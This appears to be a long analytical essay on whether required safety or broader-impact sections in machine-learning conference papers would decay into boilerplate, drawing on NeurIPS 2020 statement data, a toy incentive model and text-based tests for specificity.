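# Mandatory safety sections in machine-learning papers: would the requirement decay into boilerplate?

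## What a required safety section is, and why it might turn into boilerplate

A required safety section is a part of a research paper in which the authors must state the risks their work creates or affects, and what they did about them. Some researchers want one in every paper in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data. The field's large conferences have so far tried rules on related topics, namely effects on society, research ethics and the limits of a method. Experience with those rules is most of the evidence available for judging the proposal.

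The usual objection to requiring a safety section is that authors would soon fill it with boilerplate, meaning text that could be moved to many other papers without becoming false or less informative. An example is "Like any powerful technology, our method could be misused." A substantive statement names risks particular to the work and gives readers something to check or act on. A statement is perfunctory if it satisfies the rule but tells readers nothing particular about the work. The requirement decays if the share or quality of substantive statements falls over the years while the rule stays the same.

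Suppose a team has a new way to train a coding agent, a program that edits and runs software on a user's machine. In a limitations section, the team would admit that it had tested the method on only one programming language. An ethics statement would cover the conduct of the research, such as whether the team paid its annotators fairly and had permission to use the training data. In a broader impact statement, which covers possible good and bad consequences for society, the team might weigh cheaper software against fewer jobs for junior programmers. The safety section would cover the risk that the agent deletes files nobody told it to touch or helps a novice write malware, along with any tests the team ran for either.

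In practice the categories overlap. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook for authors and reviewers lists safety as one of eight headings under societal impact, where it means foreseeable ways in which a technology could harm, injure or kill people. Evidence about impact statements therefore applies to safety sections too, but less strongly, because the question about safety is narrower. It is harder to answer with general remarks about society, but more authors could also honestly respond with an opt-out, a statement that the question does not apply to their work.

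### How a paper reaches a conference

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. The three largest general ones are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Researchers who work on language technology also publish at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

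The 2026 round of NeurIPS is typical. The NeurIPS call for papers gave authors until 6 May to upload an anonymous paper of at most nine pages. Organisers can reject a paper without full review, which is called desk rejection, usually because it breaks a submission rule such as the one on anonymity. The other papers go to reviewers, researchers who are often authors at the same conference and who bid for the papers they want to read. Under the NeurIPS timetable, reviewers had from 29 May to 25 June to write their reviews. Authors replied in late July, and a week of discussion followed. An area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, then weighed the reviews and recommended a decision. NeurIPS's organisers told area chairs in *Refining the Review Cycle* that their judgement "largely determines our program". Reviewers and area chairs can also raise an ethics flag, which sends the submission to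 separate ethics reviewers who can comment on it but cannot reject it.

ICML and ICLR work much the same way. The ACL conferences share a pool of reviewers through ACL Rolling Review. Authors submit to one of several cycles a year, receive reviews, and then commit the reviewed paper to a particular conference.

Machine-learning conferences now receive more papers than a few careful readers could manage. NeurIPS received 4,856 submissions in 2018, according to *nips statistics* by Paper Copilot, an unofficial tracker. In 2025 it received 21,575 and accepted 5,290, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Sokolov and Kogan's *NeurIPS 2026* (2026) reports 7,896 accepted papers in the main track for 2026. ICML (2026) reported 24,661 submissions and 6,552 acceptances, and Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview* lists 19,809 submissions,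 5,343 acceptances and 903 desk rejections.

NeurIPS had 21,921 technical reviewers, 1,985 area chairs and 641 ethics reviewers for its 2025 submissions (NeurIPS, 2025). At four reviews per paper, each technical reviewer would have had about four papers. Assigning the safety section of every submission to one ethics reviewer would have given each ethics reviewer about 34 sections to read.

### Where the idea came from

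The proposal behind the conference rules began as a blog post in March 2018, written by a group from the Future of Computing Academy, a body of younger researchers within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). The group reissued it three years later as a preprint, *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021). They complained that computer scientists advertised the benefits of their work and left out the harms, as if doctors wrote about what a treatment cures and never about its side effects.

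The group proposed that reviewers require papers and grant proposals to address all reasonable impacts, good and bad, and to support their claims with earlier research or reputable journalism. Authors could do this in a section near the end, beside "Future Work" and "Limitations". As a first test of what is reasonable, the group suggested requiring authors to address any harm relevant to their paper that the press had reported widely. In many fields, reviewers could start immediately, without approval from organisers.

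The group wanted reviewers to enforce the requirement. In one of its examples, a paper on predicting illness from people's social media behaviour praises early diagnosis but doesn't mention privacy or discrimination. Under the proposal, reviewers would reject that paper. They would not reject a paper merely because its harms outweighed its benefits, as long as it admitted this and discussed what might reduce the harm. But if a researcher repeatedly produced such papers, the group wanted the profession to count that against them in hiring and promotion, as it would plagiarism.

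Hecht and colleagues also predicted boilerplate in their proposal. They expected some authors to take the duty lightly and stock statements to spread through whole research areas. They discouraged this, but said that even such statements "will be an improvement upon the status quo", in which hardly anyone mentioned harms.

Matthews noted in *Embracing Critical Voices* that conferences such as NeurIPS later applied the model. The ACM gave it less prominence than Matthews thought it deserved and eventually disbanded the academy. In 2020, NeurIPS required a broader impact statement with every submission, but its organisers left out most of the enforcement, since they would not reject a paper over its statement alone.

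### What people hoped for and feared

In *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) compared the new rule with older ones: the boards that approve research on human subjects, the ethics checks at some computer-security and networking conferences, and the impact statements that funders require.

One hope was that the requirement would make authors think about harms. Those who do may choose their next project differently, and a generation of such authors may make the habit normal. Another hope was that the statements would form a useful public record. Researchers know their methods better than outsiders do and can often see a misuse or a technical weakness sooner. If they write it down, other researchers can work on a fix and policymakers have more time to respond. A large body of statements would also show where researchers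 agree about a risk and where they disagree.

Prunkl and colleagues, however, listed ways the rule could fail. Statements might be uninformative, biased or too speculative. Researchers might come to resent the task, or the field might split over it along political lines. Two other dangers on their list matter more to the question of boilerplate. Readers might get a false sense of security by taking a short, cheerful statement as a sign that somebody has looked into the risks. A compulsory paragraph could also trivialise the subject by giving the impression that an engineer can settle the social consequences of a technology in an afternoon. If either effect is common, an empty statement does harm and is no longer better than saying nothing.

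The most telling evidence in their article comes from a British research council's trial, described by Owen and Goldberg. Nanoscientists applying for grants had to submit a register of their projects' risks, including environmental and social ones. Very few wrote about environmental effects, and none wrote about future effects on society. Most kept to minor matters such as laboratory safety. In interviews, applicants said they lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth". Those who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines. The applicants had grant money at stake, so indifference is a poor explanation. But the trial covered only one round of applications, so it cannot show whether the registers would have improved or worsened with practice.

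### The argument for decay

Authors may write boilerplate because they are short of time and space. A real account of risks takes hours that they would rather spend on experiments. Prunkl and colleagues expected authors near a deadline to prioritise the article over the impact statement, especially when the statement hardly affects acceptance. At NeurIPS in 2026, authors may discuss harms anywhere in the paper, but any discussion in the main text counts toward the nine-page limit.

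Candour can also hurt authors. A frank description of a serious misuse gives a doubtful reviewer a reason to reject the paper, and may worry an employer. Prunkl and colleagues thought that researchers at companies had particular reason to play down risks, since their employers have commercial interests and legal liability to consider. In its handbook, NeurIPS tells reviewers to reward authors for openness about limitations and harms, presumably because some reviewers would not do so unprompted. Authors cannot know in advance which reviewers will follow that advice.

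An author who writes nothing of substance in the safety section runs little risk, because reviewers are busy. Su and Su write in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that submissions have grown far faster than the supply of good reviewers. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, the programme chairs, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, describe concern about a mass of submissions that do little for the field, and say generative AI has added to it. A reviewer with several papers to read in four weeks will look first at the proofs and the experiments.

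Empty statements can then spread by imitation, because newcomers learn what a paper looks like from accepted papers. If some of these contain an empty statement, a newcomer can reasonably conclude that the conference expects one. NeurIPS submissions more than quadrupled between 2018 and 2025, so in any recent year many authors have probably been learning the form this way.

Language models have made boilerplate easier to produce. A model can write a plausible paragraph about risks in seconds, using the paper's own vocabulary so that the paragraph no longer looks copied. The chairs of the position-paper track at NeurIPS (2026) required substantially human writing. They called AI-written papers an acute risk to peer review and described the text as "often slick". Sokolov and Kogan report that the chairs desk-rejected 178 of 969 submissions after a check for AI text. The main track doesn't require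 human writing. Its authors may use any tool to write a paper if they take responsibility for its correctness and originality. The correctness rule does little to prevent generic paragraphs on risks, because they are seldom incorrect.

People who argue that safety sections would decay often cite lack of time, fear of being candid and overworked reviewers. These problems would make the sections poor from the first year, so they don't explain why the sections would get worse. The reasons to expect decline are that authors copy earlier sections, text becomes easier to produce, and the supply of reviewers falls further behind the number of submissions.

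### A small model

A toy calculation makes the difference plainer. The numbers are invented for illustration, and everything is in hours of an author's time.

Let c be the extra time that a substantive statement takes compared with a stock one, and s the expected cost of candour. Let r be the private benefit of writing the statement properly, such as spotting a flaw before somebody else does. Let q be the chance that a reviewer notices an empty statement, and L the loss to the author if that happens. The author writes substantively when

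qL + r > c + s.

If L = 100 (roughly the work of revising and resubmitting a rejected paper), r = 1, c = 3 and s = 2, the condition becomes 100q + 1 > 5. The author then makes the effort only if q is above 4%.

Now suppose that q falls as boilerplate becomes more common, because an empty statement stands out less and reviewers stop seeing it as a fault. Let q be 8% multiplied by (1 − b), where b is the share of statements that are boilerplate.

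| Share of boilerplate (b) | Chance of notice (q) | qL + r | c + s | The author writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8% | 9 | 5 | substantively |
| 25% | 6% | 7 | 5 | substantively |
| 50% | 4% | 5 | 5 | either way |
| 75% | 2% | 3 | 5 | boilerplate |
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 5 | boilerplate |

In this model, the tipping point comes when half of the safety sections are boilerplate. The share of boilerplate drifts towards zero at a conference that starts at 40% and towards 100% at one that starts at 60%, even though the rule and the authors' motives are the same at both. The first year or two would therefore matter a great deal. Real authors differ in their scruples and in how much effort a safety section takes them, so an actual slide into boilerplate would be slower and probably incomplete.

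If language models cut the time needed to write a stock statement from an hour to zero, c rises from 3 to 4. The threshold for q then rises to 5%, and the tipping point falls to a boilerplate share of 37.5%. At a conference that had been stable at 40%, the boilerplate share would start to rise even if the rule stayed the same.

The loss L matters even more. If reviewers cannot reject a paper over its statement, the worst outcome may be a request for a better paragraph, a loss of say 10 hours including the annoyance. The threshold then rises to 40%, far above the model's maximum of 8%, so everyone writes boilerplate from the start rather than drifting into it.

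The tipping happens only because q falls as boilerplate spreads, and organisers could prevent that fall. They could pick 5% of submissions at random, have someone read those safety sections properly, and reject any paper whose section was empty. At the size of NeurIPS 2025, that is about 1,080 papers, fewer than two for each ethics reviewer. If the readers reliably recognised empty sections, q would stay at 5% however many authors wrote boilerplate, which is enough to prevent the tipping if the model's other values are as first assumed. That reliability is far from certain, since readers would have to agree on how to tell a substantive statement from an empty one.

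### The case against decay

Both sides of the dispute already appeared in the comments on Ofer's *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement* (2020), a post on the forum LessWrong. One commenter, Gordon Seidoh Worley, expected many bad sections, with "extra fluff" as the worst outcome, but thought the rule might still make concern for safety normal in the field over time. Another, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, wrote only that Goodhart's law was "poised to strike". Goodhart's law is the rule of thumb that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it.

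Worley's expectation is plausible because the decay argument assumes that the time required stays fixed, whereas people get quicker at things they do every year. An author's fifth safety section should take less time than the first, and a research group that has worked out how its methods could go wrong can build on that work. If practice brought c down from 3 hours to 1, and a changed norm raised r from 1 to 3 because colleagues had begun to respect a good statement, the condition would reduce to 100q > 0, so any chance of notice would be enough. Imitation would also help if accepted papers contained good statements, since newcomers copy those as readily as bad ones.

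Organisers can push in the same direction. Prunkl and colleagues proposed worked examples, training, access to ethics experts, prizes for good statements and encouragement to cite them. They also noted that authors write badly when they have too little guidance and write boilerplate when the guidance is too prescriptive. The nanoscientists' complaint suggests that too little guidance is a real problem. The designers of forms such as x-risk sheets, which are questionnaires about catastrophic risk, have tried to find out whether pointed questions avoid boilerplate.

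Language models can reduce boilerplate as well as encourage it. An author can use one to look for misuses that the team missed, so a good statement takes less time to write. With c at 1 hour and the other original values unchanged, the tipping point rises to a boilerplate share of 75%. A conference could also raise q with little effort by having a model pick out sections that would fit any paper.

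A required safety section could also be useful even if the statements in it don't improve, because it puts them on the record under their authors' names. If a team writes that it sees no route to misuse and someone finds one within a month, critics can quote the sentence back, and the team's next denial will carry less weight. This works best against statements that are specific and wrong. Nobody can hold a team to the remark that any technology can be misused, because it is always true. Careful authors will know this, so the risk of later embarrassment may push some of them towards boilerplate.

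### Three claims in one objection

"It would just become boilerplate" can mean that safety statements will be poor from the start, that they will get worse over time, or that they are useless even when they are good. People switch between these claims, although each needs different evidence and a different response.

A sample of statements from a rule's first year can settle whether they start out poor. The claim that they do is the least surprising of these claims, given how the nanoscientists fared. It is also weak evidence against a rule, because first attempts at most things are poor. The natural responses are guidance and some checking.

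To show that statements get worse over time, we need samples from at least two years under an unchanged rule, judged by the same standard. Otherwise, statements may get shorter or less detailed because the organisers rewrote the rule, or because more of the papers are theoretical and can often honestly opt out. Bad statements in the first year aren't evidence of decay either, since statements that start out bad have less room to get worse.

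A well-written safety section could still be useless. Prunkl and colleagues give the best reason to take this possibility seriously. Review boards and funders look at a project before it begins, whereas authors write a conference statement when the research is finished. By then, even an excellent account of the risks cannot change what the team built, but it can still affect whether the team releases its code, what safeguards go with it, and what the team or its readers do next. To test for these effects, someone would have to trace those decisions after publication, because counting substantive statements would not measure them.

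## How to tell a substantive statement from a perfunctory one

The cheapest tests of a safety section use only its text. It takes more work to find out when the authors wrote it and who reviewed it, and more still to trace whether it changed anything. Two invented statements show how the text tests behave. Both belong to the same paper on cloning voices, and each is 50 words long. The generic one reads:

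> Our work advances speech synthesis and could benefit many applications, including accessibility, education and entertainment. However, like any generative technology, it could be misused by malicious actors for impersonation, fraud or disinformation. We encourage practitioners to deploy such systems responsibly and support further research on safety, fairness and user privacy.

In the specific one, VoxGate is an imaginary product that checks callers' identity by their voices:

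> Six seconds of speech was enough to clone a voice. The clones fooled the VoxGate speaker-verification system in 41% of 500 trials, most often for speakers over 70. The method may help patients who are losing their speech to ALS. We are releasing the code but withholding the weights until VoxGate's developers patch the system.

The "malicious actors" are drawn from real statements. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, found that they were a recurring theme in the statements NeurIPS required in 2020.

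### Tests on the text

The simplest test is to count the opt-outs. Neither invented statement is an opt-out, but real statements can be hard to classify. In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) assumed that any NeurIPS statement of more than 60 words was a genuine attempt, and read the 361 shorter ones by hand. They found 74 ambiguous and counted 45 of those as opt-outs, which gave a rate of about 10%. Different decisions on the ambiguous statements could have put the rate anywhere from 7% to 11%.

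Length is easier to measure but less informative. The impact statement in *Tool-Genesis* (2026) is just the ICML template's instructions to authors, left in place. It is about 170 words long, so the 60-word rule would have classed it as a genuine attempt. The invented statements are the same length as each other, so length can't distinguish them either.

A keyword test does worse than that. The generic statement contains all eight terms on a list of risk vocabulary (misuse, malicious, impersonation, fraud, disinformation, safety, fairness and privacy), while the specific statement contains none. A program that checked for adequate length and plenty of risk vocabulary would pass the generic statement instead of the specific one.

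Near-duplicate wording is a better sign. Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2014), in *Textual Analysis and International Financial Reporting*, listed four-word phrases that were extremely common in the annual reports of a country's companies. A report's boilerplate score is the percentage of its words in sentences that contain at least one such phrase. Suppose a conference's list includes "be misused by malicious" and "support further research on". The last two sentences of the generic statement would then count, giving it a score of 70% (35 of its 50 words), while the specific statement would score zero. But an author could bring the generic statement's score down to zero too by replacing those phrases with "criminals could use it for" and "welcome more work on".

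Shared wording can also be useful to readers. Lang and Stice-Lawrence compared whole reports by cosine similarity, which runs from 0 for texts with no words in common to 1 for texts that use the same words in the same proportions. They treated high similarity within an industry as a merit because it helps investors compare companies. Repetition over time doesn't prove that a text is empty either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why We Need Mutual Fund Boilerplate* reports that about 80% of the wording on strategy and risk in mutual funds' filings recurs from year to year, and argues that this is not a failure. A laboratory that applies one careful release policy to five papers has good reason to describe it in the same words each time.

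*Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018) distinguishes standardised wording from non-specific wording. A statement can be vague or precise whether its wording is original or standard.

Specificity needs its own measure, and Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, devised one for the risk sections of American companies' annual reports. The regulator had told companies not to list risks that could apply to any firm. Their program counted the names of people, places and organisations, percentages, sums of money, times and dates, then divided the total by the number of words. The average was about five per 100 words. To check the measure, they asked accounting students to rate 95 of the sections for specificity from 1 to 5. The correlation between the ratings and the program's scores was 0.51, so the scores explain only about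 a quarter of the variation in the ratings.

Those categories would miss most of what matters in a machine-learning paper. A suitable count would cover named systems, affected groups, quantities and sources. The specific statement has six such items: six seconds, VoxGate, 41%, 500 trials, speakers over 70 and patients with ALS. That makes 12 per 100 words, against zero for the generic one. But the count doesn't measure whether the details are true or important. "We trained the model in Oregon for 312 hours in March 2026" would score very well but give no information about fraud.

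Balance compares the benefits and harms in a statement. Ashurst and colleagues estimated it by counting synonyms of words such as "positive" and "negative". They called this a crude proxy because it misses implied benefits, such as a use in healthcare. The generic statement has three benefits and three harms when counted by hand, and the specific one has one of each, so both are perfectly balanced. The test is useful for catching broader impact statements that are really advertisements, but it matters less for a safety section, whose subject is risk.

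The swap test is to check whether the statement would still fit another paper. Hope and colleagues gave their student raters much the same test, defining specific information as information that "cannot be applied to other firms". Their vaguest sample sentence described a firm facing fierce competition globally, and their most specific described Google's search business in the United States, the source of 30% of its profit, facing competition from Microsoft's Bing. The comparison paper should be closely related, because almost any statement about voices would look out of place in a paper on protein folding. All three sentences of the generic statement would fit another voice-cloning paper. Of the four sentences in the specific statement, only the one about ALS would.

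| Test | Generic statement | Specific statement |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | no | no |
| Length | 50 words | 50 words |
| Risk keywords | 8 | 0 |
| Words in sentences with stock phrases | 70% | 0% |
| Specific items per 100 words | 0 | 12 |
| Benefits and harms | 3 and 3 | 1 and 1 |
| Sentences that fit another voice-cloning paper | 3 of 3 | 1 of 4 |

Real statements are harder to judge. *Attention-Discounted Adaptive Sampler for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) presents a faster way to generate text from existing models. In the NeurIPS checklist at the end of the paper, the authors mention automated spam and low-quality content, and add that such risks are "inherited from the underlying models". *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) is about a different sampling method, and its authors also write that any impacts would be inherited, in their case from the system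 that uses the method. Either answer would fit the other paper if the names were changed. Both may still be accurate, because methods for sampling from existing models share most of their risks. The swap test can show that a statement lacks specifics, but only someone who knows the work can tell whether there were any to report.

### When "nothing to add" is the right answer

"Nothing to add" is an accurate safety section for a paper proving that a well-known algorithm needs fewer training examples than earlier proofs suggested, because the algorithm and what people can do with it haven't changed. A paragraph about deepfakes in that paper would be boilerplate. Under the NeurIPS guidance, reproduced in the checklist of *Express Language Modeling* (2026), authors should point out a direct path to a harmful use, but they need not mention that a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks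 might let someone train a deepfake generator faster.

Ashurst and colleagues found that a quarter of theory papers at NeurIPS 2020 opted out, compared with 2% of applied papers. A high opt-out rate may therefore mean only that a conference accepts a lot of theory. If organisers pressed authors to bring the rate down, many theorists would presumably respond with boilerplate.

Still, authors do not always use the theoretical nature of their work as an excuse. Of the 300 statements that Nanayakkara and colleagues read, 27 gave it as a reason to expect no consequences, or no harmful ones. Another 30 mentioned it but went on to discuss possible or indirect consequences.

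An opt-out that gives a reason is much easier to judge than a bare "not applicable", because readers have a specific claim to dispute. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* answers "N/A" on the ground that its method has no direct path to an application and adds no risks to those of the underlying models. A sceptic could reply that more varied samples give someone probing a model's safeguards more chances of getting an answer the model should have refused to give.

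### How the statement came about, and what followed

Earlier preprints and project records can show whether the authors wrote about risks during the project or only added a passage after acceptance. Time spent is a weaker clue. In a small survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, most authors spent less than two hours on their 2020 statement. That may be too little for a paper on a voice-cloning system, but it is ample for a proof.

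Review by an outsider who can ask for changes is a good sign, but reviewers may let generic text through or even favour it. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* reports that American judges were less likely to find companies' risk warnings inadequate when the warnings were longer and less specific. One likely reason is that a vague warning covers more of the things that might go wrong. A conference reviewer who only checks for a mention of misuse will pass the generic voice-cloning statement for the same reason.

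The most telling tests check whether the research itself changed. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, followed papers that received an ethics flag at ICLR and were later resubmitted or posted elsewhere. For each paper, they identified the reviewer's concern and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. They classed new wording about limitations, harms or claims as rhetorical. They counted a revision as a change in the research only if it altered methods, such as data or experiments, or procedures, such as consent, access or release. Only 17% of the resubmissions met this standard.

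The same test works on a safety section. The specific voice-cloning statement commits the team to withholding the weights until VoxGate has a patch, and anyone can check a year later whether they did, whereas the generic one contains no commitment to check. The test can be unfair to careful teams, though, because if they saw the risk early and designed around it, the two versions of the paper will show no change. Comparing versions also cannot establish why authors changed something, so Nishi and colleagues interviewed some of them.

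Another strong test is whether independent experts see the same risks. The experts would read the paper without its safety section and list the risks themselves, and somebody would then compare their lists with the authors'. The comparison has to be detailed, because if an expert's entry is simply "fraud", a generic statement will match it and one that describes how the fraud would work may not. The test also needs several experts, because they will disagree. In most of the 25 review histories that Nishi and colleagues read closely, only one of three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern. The level of agreement among the experts is therefore a sensible benchmark. If two experts typically share 40% of their risks, authors who match 40% of an expert's list have done as well as another expert would.

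### What would show decay

A study of decay needs a rule that stayed the same throughout the period and fixed criteria for judging the statements. It could sample 300 statements from each of five years, keeping the mix of subjects the same, then remove the dates and shuffle them. Two coders would apply the swap test and the specificity count to the whole set at once, so that their standards could not drift from year to year.

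By coding 300 statements a year, the coders could detect a large decline in the substantive share but not a small one. If the share fell from 40% to 30%, the fall would be about 2.6 times the standard error of the difference, which is about 4 percentage points. A fall from 40% to 35% would be only 1.3 times the standard error and could easily be chance. To detect the smaller fall reliably, the coders would need about 1,500 statements a year.

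Coding criteria are hard to keep fixed. In *What Limits Us?*, Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort the contents of limitations sections from six years of ACL and EMNLP, another large language-technology conference. Their list of limitation types grew from 18 to 40, mostly after the first round. Adding types is sensible in a survey of topics, but in a study of decay it could make later sections look richer because the coders had more types to find. The coders would have to apply the final list to every year. Even the human coders agreed only moderately, at 0.644 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

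Several other changes can look like decay, or hide it:

- **Growth.** EMNLP accepted 1,376 papers in 2022 and 3,214 in 2025, by Thaeprasit and colleagues' count. If newcomers write worse statements, the average falls even though nobody's own writing has deteriorated. Following the same research groups over time would separate the two effects. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, did this for American annual reports by repeating their analysis on a constant set of companies.
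- **Changing topics.** Suppose half of applied papers and a tenth of theory papers have substantive statements every year. If theory grows from 20% to 40% of the programme, the overall share drops from 42% to 34%. Holding the mix of subjects constant removes the drop.
- **New guidance.** A revised template or a worked example can change statements overnight. Dyer and colleagues traced most of the growth in the length of annual reports to new requirements.
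- **Language-model drafting.** According to *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025), computer scientists took it up rapidly in 2023, just after the ACL conferences began to require limitations sections. Other fields followed. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) puts the share of astronomy papers with traces of it at 20% in 2024, 54% in 2025 and 87% in the first half of 2026. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) has a figure of almost 90% for biomedicine by the end of 2025.

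One way to allow for model drafting is to compare the safety sections with another part of the same papers, such as the conclusion. If the share of generic sentences rose from 20% to 35% in safety sections and from 10% to 20% in conclusions, only 5 of the 15 percentage points would be peculiar to the safety sections. A researcher who wants to know whether people tire of a rule should subtract the other 10, but an organiser choosing a rule for next year should leave them in, because the papers submitted under that rule will also include model-drafted text.

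A steady or rising share of substantive statements under an unchanged rule would be evidence against decay, especially if independent experts also found the risks well chosen. A rise in specificity alone would be weaker evidence, because a language model can now supply plausible details. The study would also have to run long enough to detect a reversal. In the non-US annual reports that Lang and Stice-Lawrence examined, boilerplate increased during the first half of the period from 1998 to 2011 and then declined, so a study that ended halfway through would have found only the increase. Boilerplate also fell, relative to a control group, among companies that had to adopt international accounting standards. Because those companies were under new rules, their improvement doesn't show that practice alone makes statements better.

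## NeurIPS 2020: a broader impact statement in every paper

NeurIPS required a broader impact statement in 2020 and dropped the requirement the next spring. One year is too short to show whether the statements would decay into boilerplate, but since every accepted paper had to include one, the 2020 papers are an unusually complete record of what authors write when such a rule is new.

### What the organisers asked for

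NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) required every paper to include a statement of the work's possible impact, covering its ethical aspects and its "future societal consequences", both good and bad. The statement did not count toward the paper's eight-page limit, so authors could write as much as they liked.

In its FAQ for authors, NeurIPS (2020) also let people opt out if their work was very theoretical, or so general that they foresaw no particular application. It gave theorists a sentence to use: "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence." It gave everyone else the openings of three sentences, on the benefits of the work, its possible negative consequences and what might happen if the system failed. It also linked to the proposal by Hecht and colleagues, two blog posts of advice and one finished example.

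The organisers seem to have settled the reviewers' part late. In VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020), Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, said the statements would appear only in the final versions of papers, to keep reviewing anonymous, but authors had to include them at submission. On the form in NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020), reviewers answered yes, no or only partially to a question about whether the authors had adequately addressed the broader impact of their work. The question came after the overall score, and the organisers had promised not to reject any paper solely because of its statement. NeurIPS's *AC & SAC Guidelines* (2020), written for the area chairs who weighed the reviews, don't mention the statement. A reviewer who answered "no" therefore had no reason to expect anything to follow, and under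 those conditions nearly everyone in the toy model above writes boilerplate from the start.

An author who knew of an ethical problem in a paper was slightly safer not mentioning it. Reviewers could also raise an ethics flag, and the call allowed NeurIPS to reject a paper on ethical grounds however good its science was. Jessica Hullman, a co-author of the study by Nanayakkara and colleagues, pointed out in *The NeurIPS 2020 broader impacts experiment* (2020) that a convincing statement might alert a reviewer to a problem they would otherwise have missed.

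The risk of rejection over an impact statement was very small. The conference had 22 ethics reviewers, who saw a paper only if a reviewer had flagged it and its technical reviews were strong. According to Prunkl and colleagues, they saw 13 of more than 9,400 submissions. NeurIPS rejected four of the 13 and accepted seven on conditions. For some of the seven, the authors had to rewrite the impact statement thoroughly and explain risks and remedies more clearly, while others had to remove a problematic dataset. About 9% of all submissions lacked the required section, according to the chairs' figures, quoted by Hullman. The chairs rejected none of them for that, but they required a statement in the final version of every accepted paper.

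### All 1,898 published statements

Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from the 1,898 papers in the conference's proceedings. The mean length was 169 words, or about seven sentences, and the median was 138. The shortest statements were just "Not applicable".

The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in the paper in which OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a large language model and a forerunner of ChatGPT. The statement discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on that analysis. The paper won one of the conference's best-paper awards. Leaving it out lowers the mean length of all statements by only about two words, but lowers the mean for the 35 papers on language processing from 340 words to 223.

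Ashurst and colleagues counted 185 opt-outs, or 10%. The rate depended heavily on the subject:

| Subject | Papers | Opt-out rate | Mean length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 |
| Optimisation | 125 | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 |
| All subjects | 1,898 | 10% | 169 |

Theory and optimisation made up 17% of the papers and, at these rates, more than 40% of the opt-outs. Only one of the 77 papers on social aspects, which included AI safety, opted out. Researchers who work on AI safety are the best placed to write a safety section, and they are not the ones anyone worries about because they already study harm.

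The authors' affiliation made less difference. The opt-out rate was 11% for papers with only academic authors and 7% for those with only company authors, though the second figure is based on only eight statements. Prunkl and colleagues had feared that company researchers would play down risks. The opt-out rates don't support that fear, but they don't rule it out either, because an author can write a long statement and still play down the risks.

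The wording of the statements was more positive than negative. On average, a statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", and 1.3 synonyms of "strength" and 0.6 of "limitation". A fifth of the statements contained no synonym of "negative". Ashurst and colleagues suggest that some authors may have confused the task with the impact sections of grant applications, in which funders mostly want to hear about benefits.

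The word counts also roughly indicate how much the statements dealt with safety. The word "safety" occurs 202 times, so at most about one statement in nine contains it. "Privacy" occurs 403 times. Authors can describe a danger without using the word "safety", but it seems that few responded to a general question about society by discussing safety. A conference that asked only about safety might get more material on it. It might also see an opt-out rate above 10%, since authors could no longer write about privacy or jobs instead.

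### What the 60-word rule could miss

The 10% figure depends on the sorting rule described in the previous section. Under that rule, Ashurst and colleagues counted 1,537 statements, or 81% of the total, as attempts only because they were longer than 60 words. About half of the shorter statements were opt-outs.

Two of the 74 statements they found ambiguous show what the rule could miss. In one, the authors foresaw no impacts beyond those "well understood by now". In the other, the authors wrote that their method "brings risk" but did not say what the risk was. If either team had padded the same thought to 61 words, it would have counted as an attempt without anyone looking at it. The sentence openings in the FAQ made padding easy. They total 39 words, so an author who added eight words to each would have a 63-word statement.

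Nobody knows how many of the longer statements were like this. If one in ten were, the number of papers that said nothing would rise from 185 to about 339, or 18%. That figure would still leave out ordinary boilerplate, because a long paragraph about malicious actors and responsible use counts as a genuine attempt under this measure. The 90% who opted in all wrote something, but the share who wrote something substantive is unknown.

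People can read these figures as a success or a failure. Two words would have satisfied the rule, yet 90% of papers attempted to discuss broader impact. So did three-quarters of theory papers, even though NeurIPS had told theorists they didn't need to. Ashurst and colleagues treat this as evidence that the requirement made authors reflect. A more pessimistic reading is that the attempts were short, typically one paragraph, when authors had unlimited space to discuss the consequences of months of work.

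Few authors boycotted the exercise, so the hopeful reading is right that they were willing to take part, more so than their incentives alone would lead one to expect. The gloomy reading puts too much weight on how short the statements were. NeurIPS's own example was 191 words long, so authors had good reason to think the organisers wanted a paragraph, and a paragraph is long enough to describe a particular risk and a test for it. Finding out whether the statements did this required reading them.

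### What 300 of the statements contained

Nanayakkara and colleagues put the 2020 papers in random order, and one of the team sorted passages from their statements into themes, which all three discussed throughout. They stopped after 300 statements, when new ones added almost nothing, and then counted how often selected themes occurred. They did not count how many statements were specific or vague, so their findings on that point describe the range but give no proportions.

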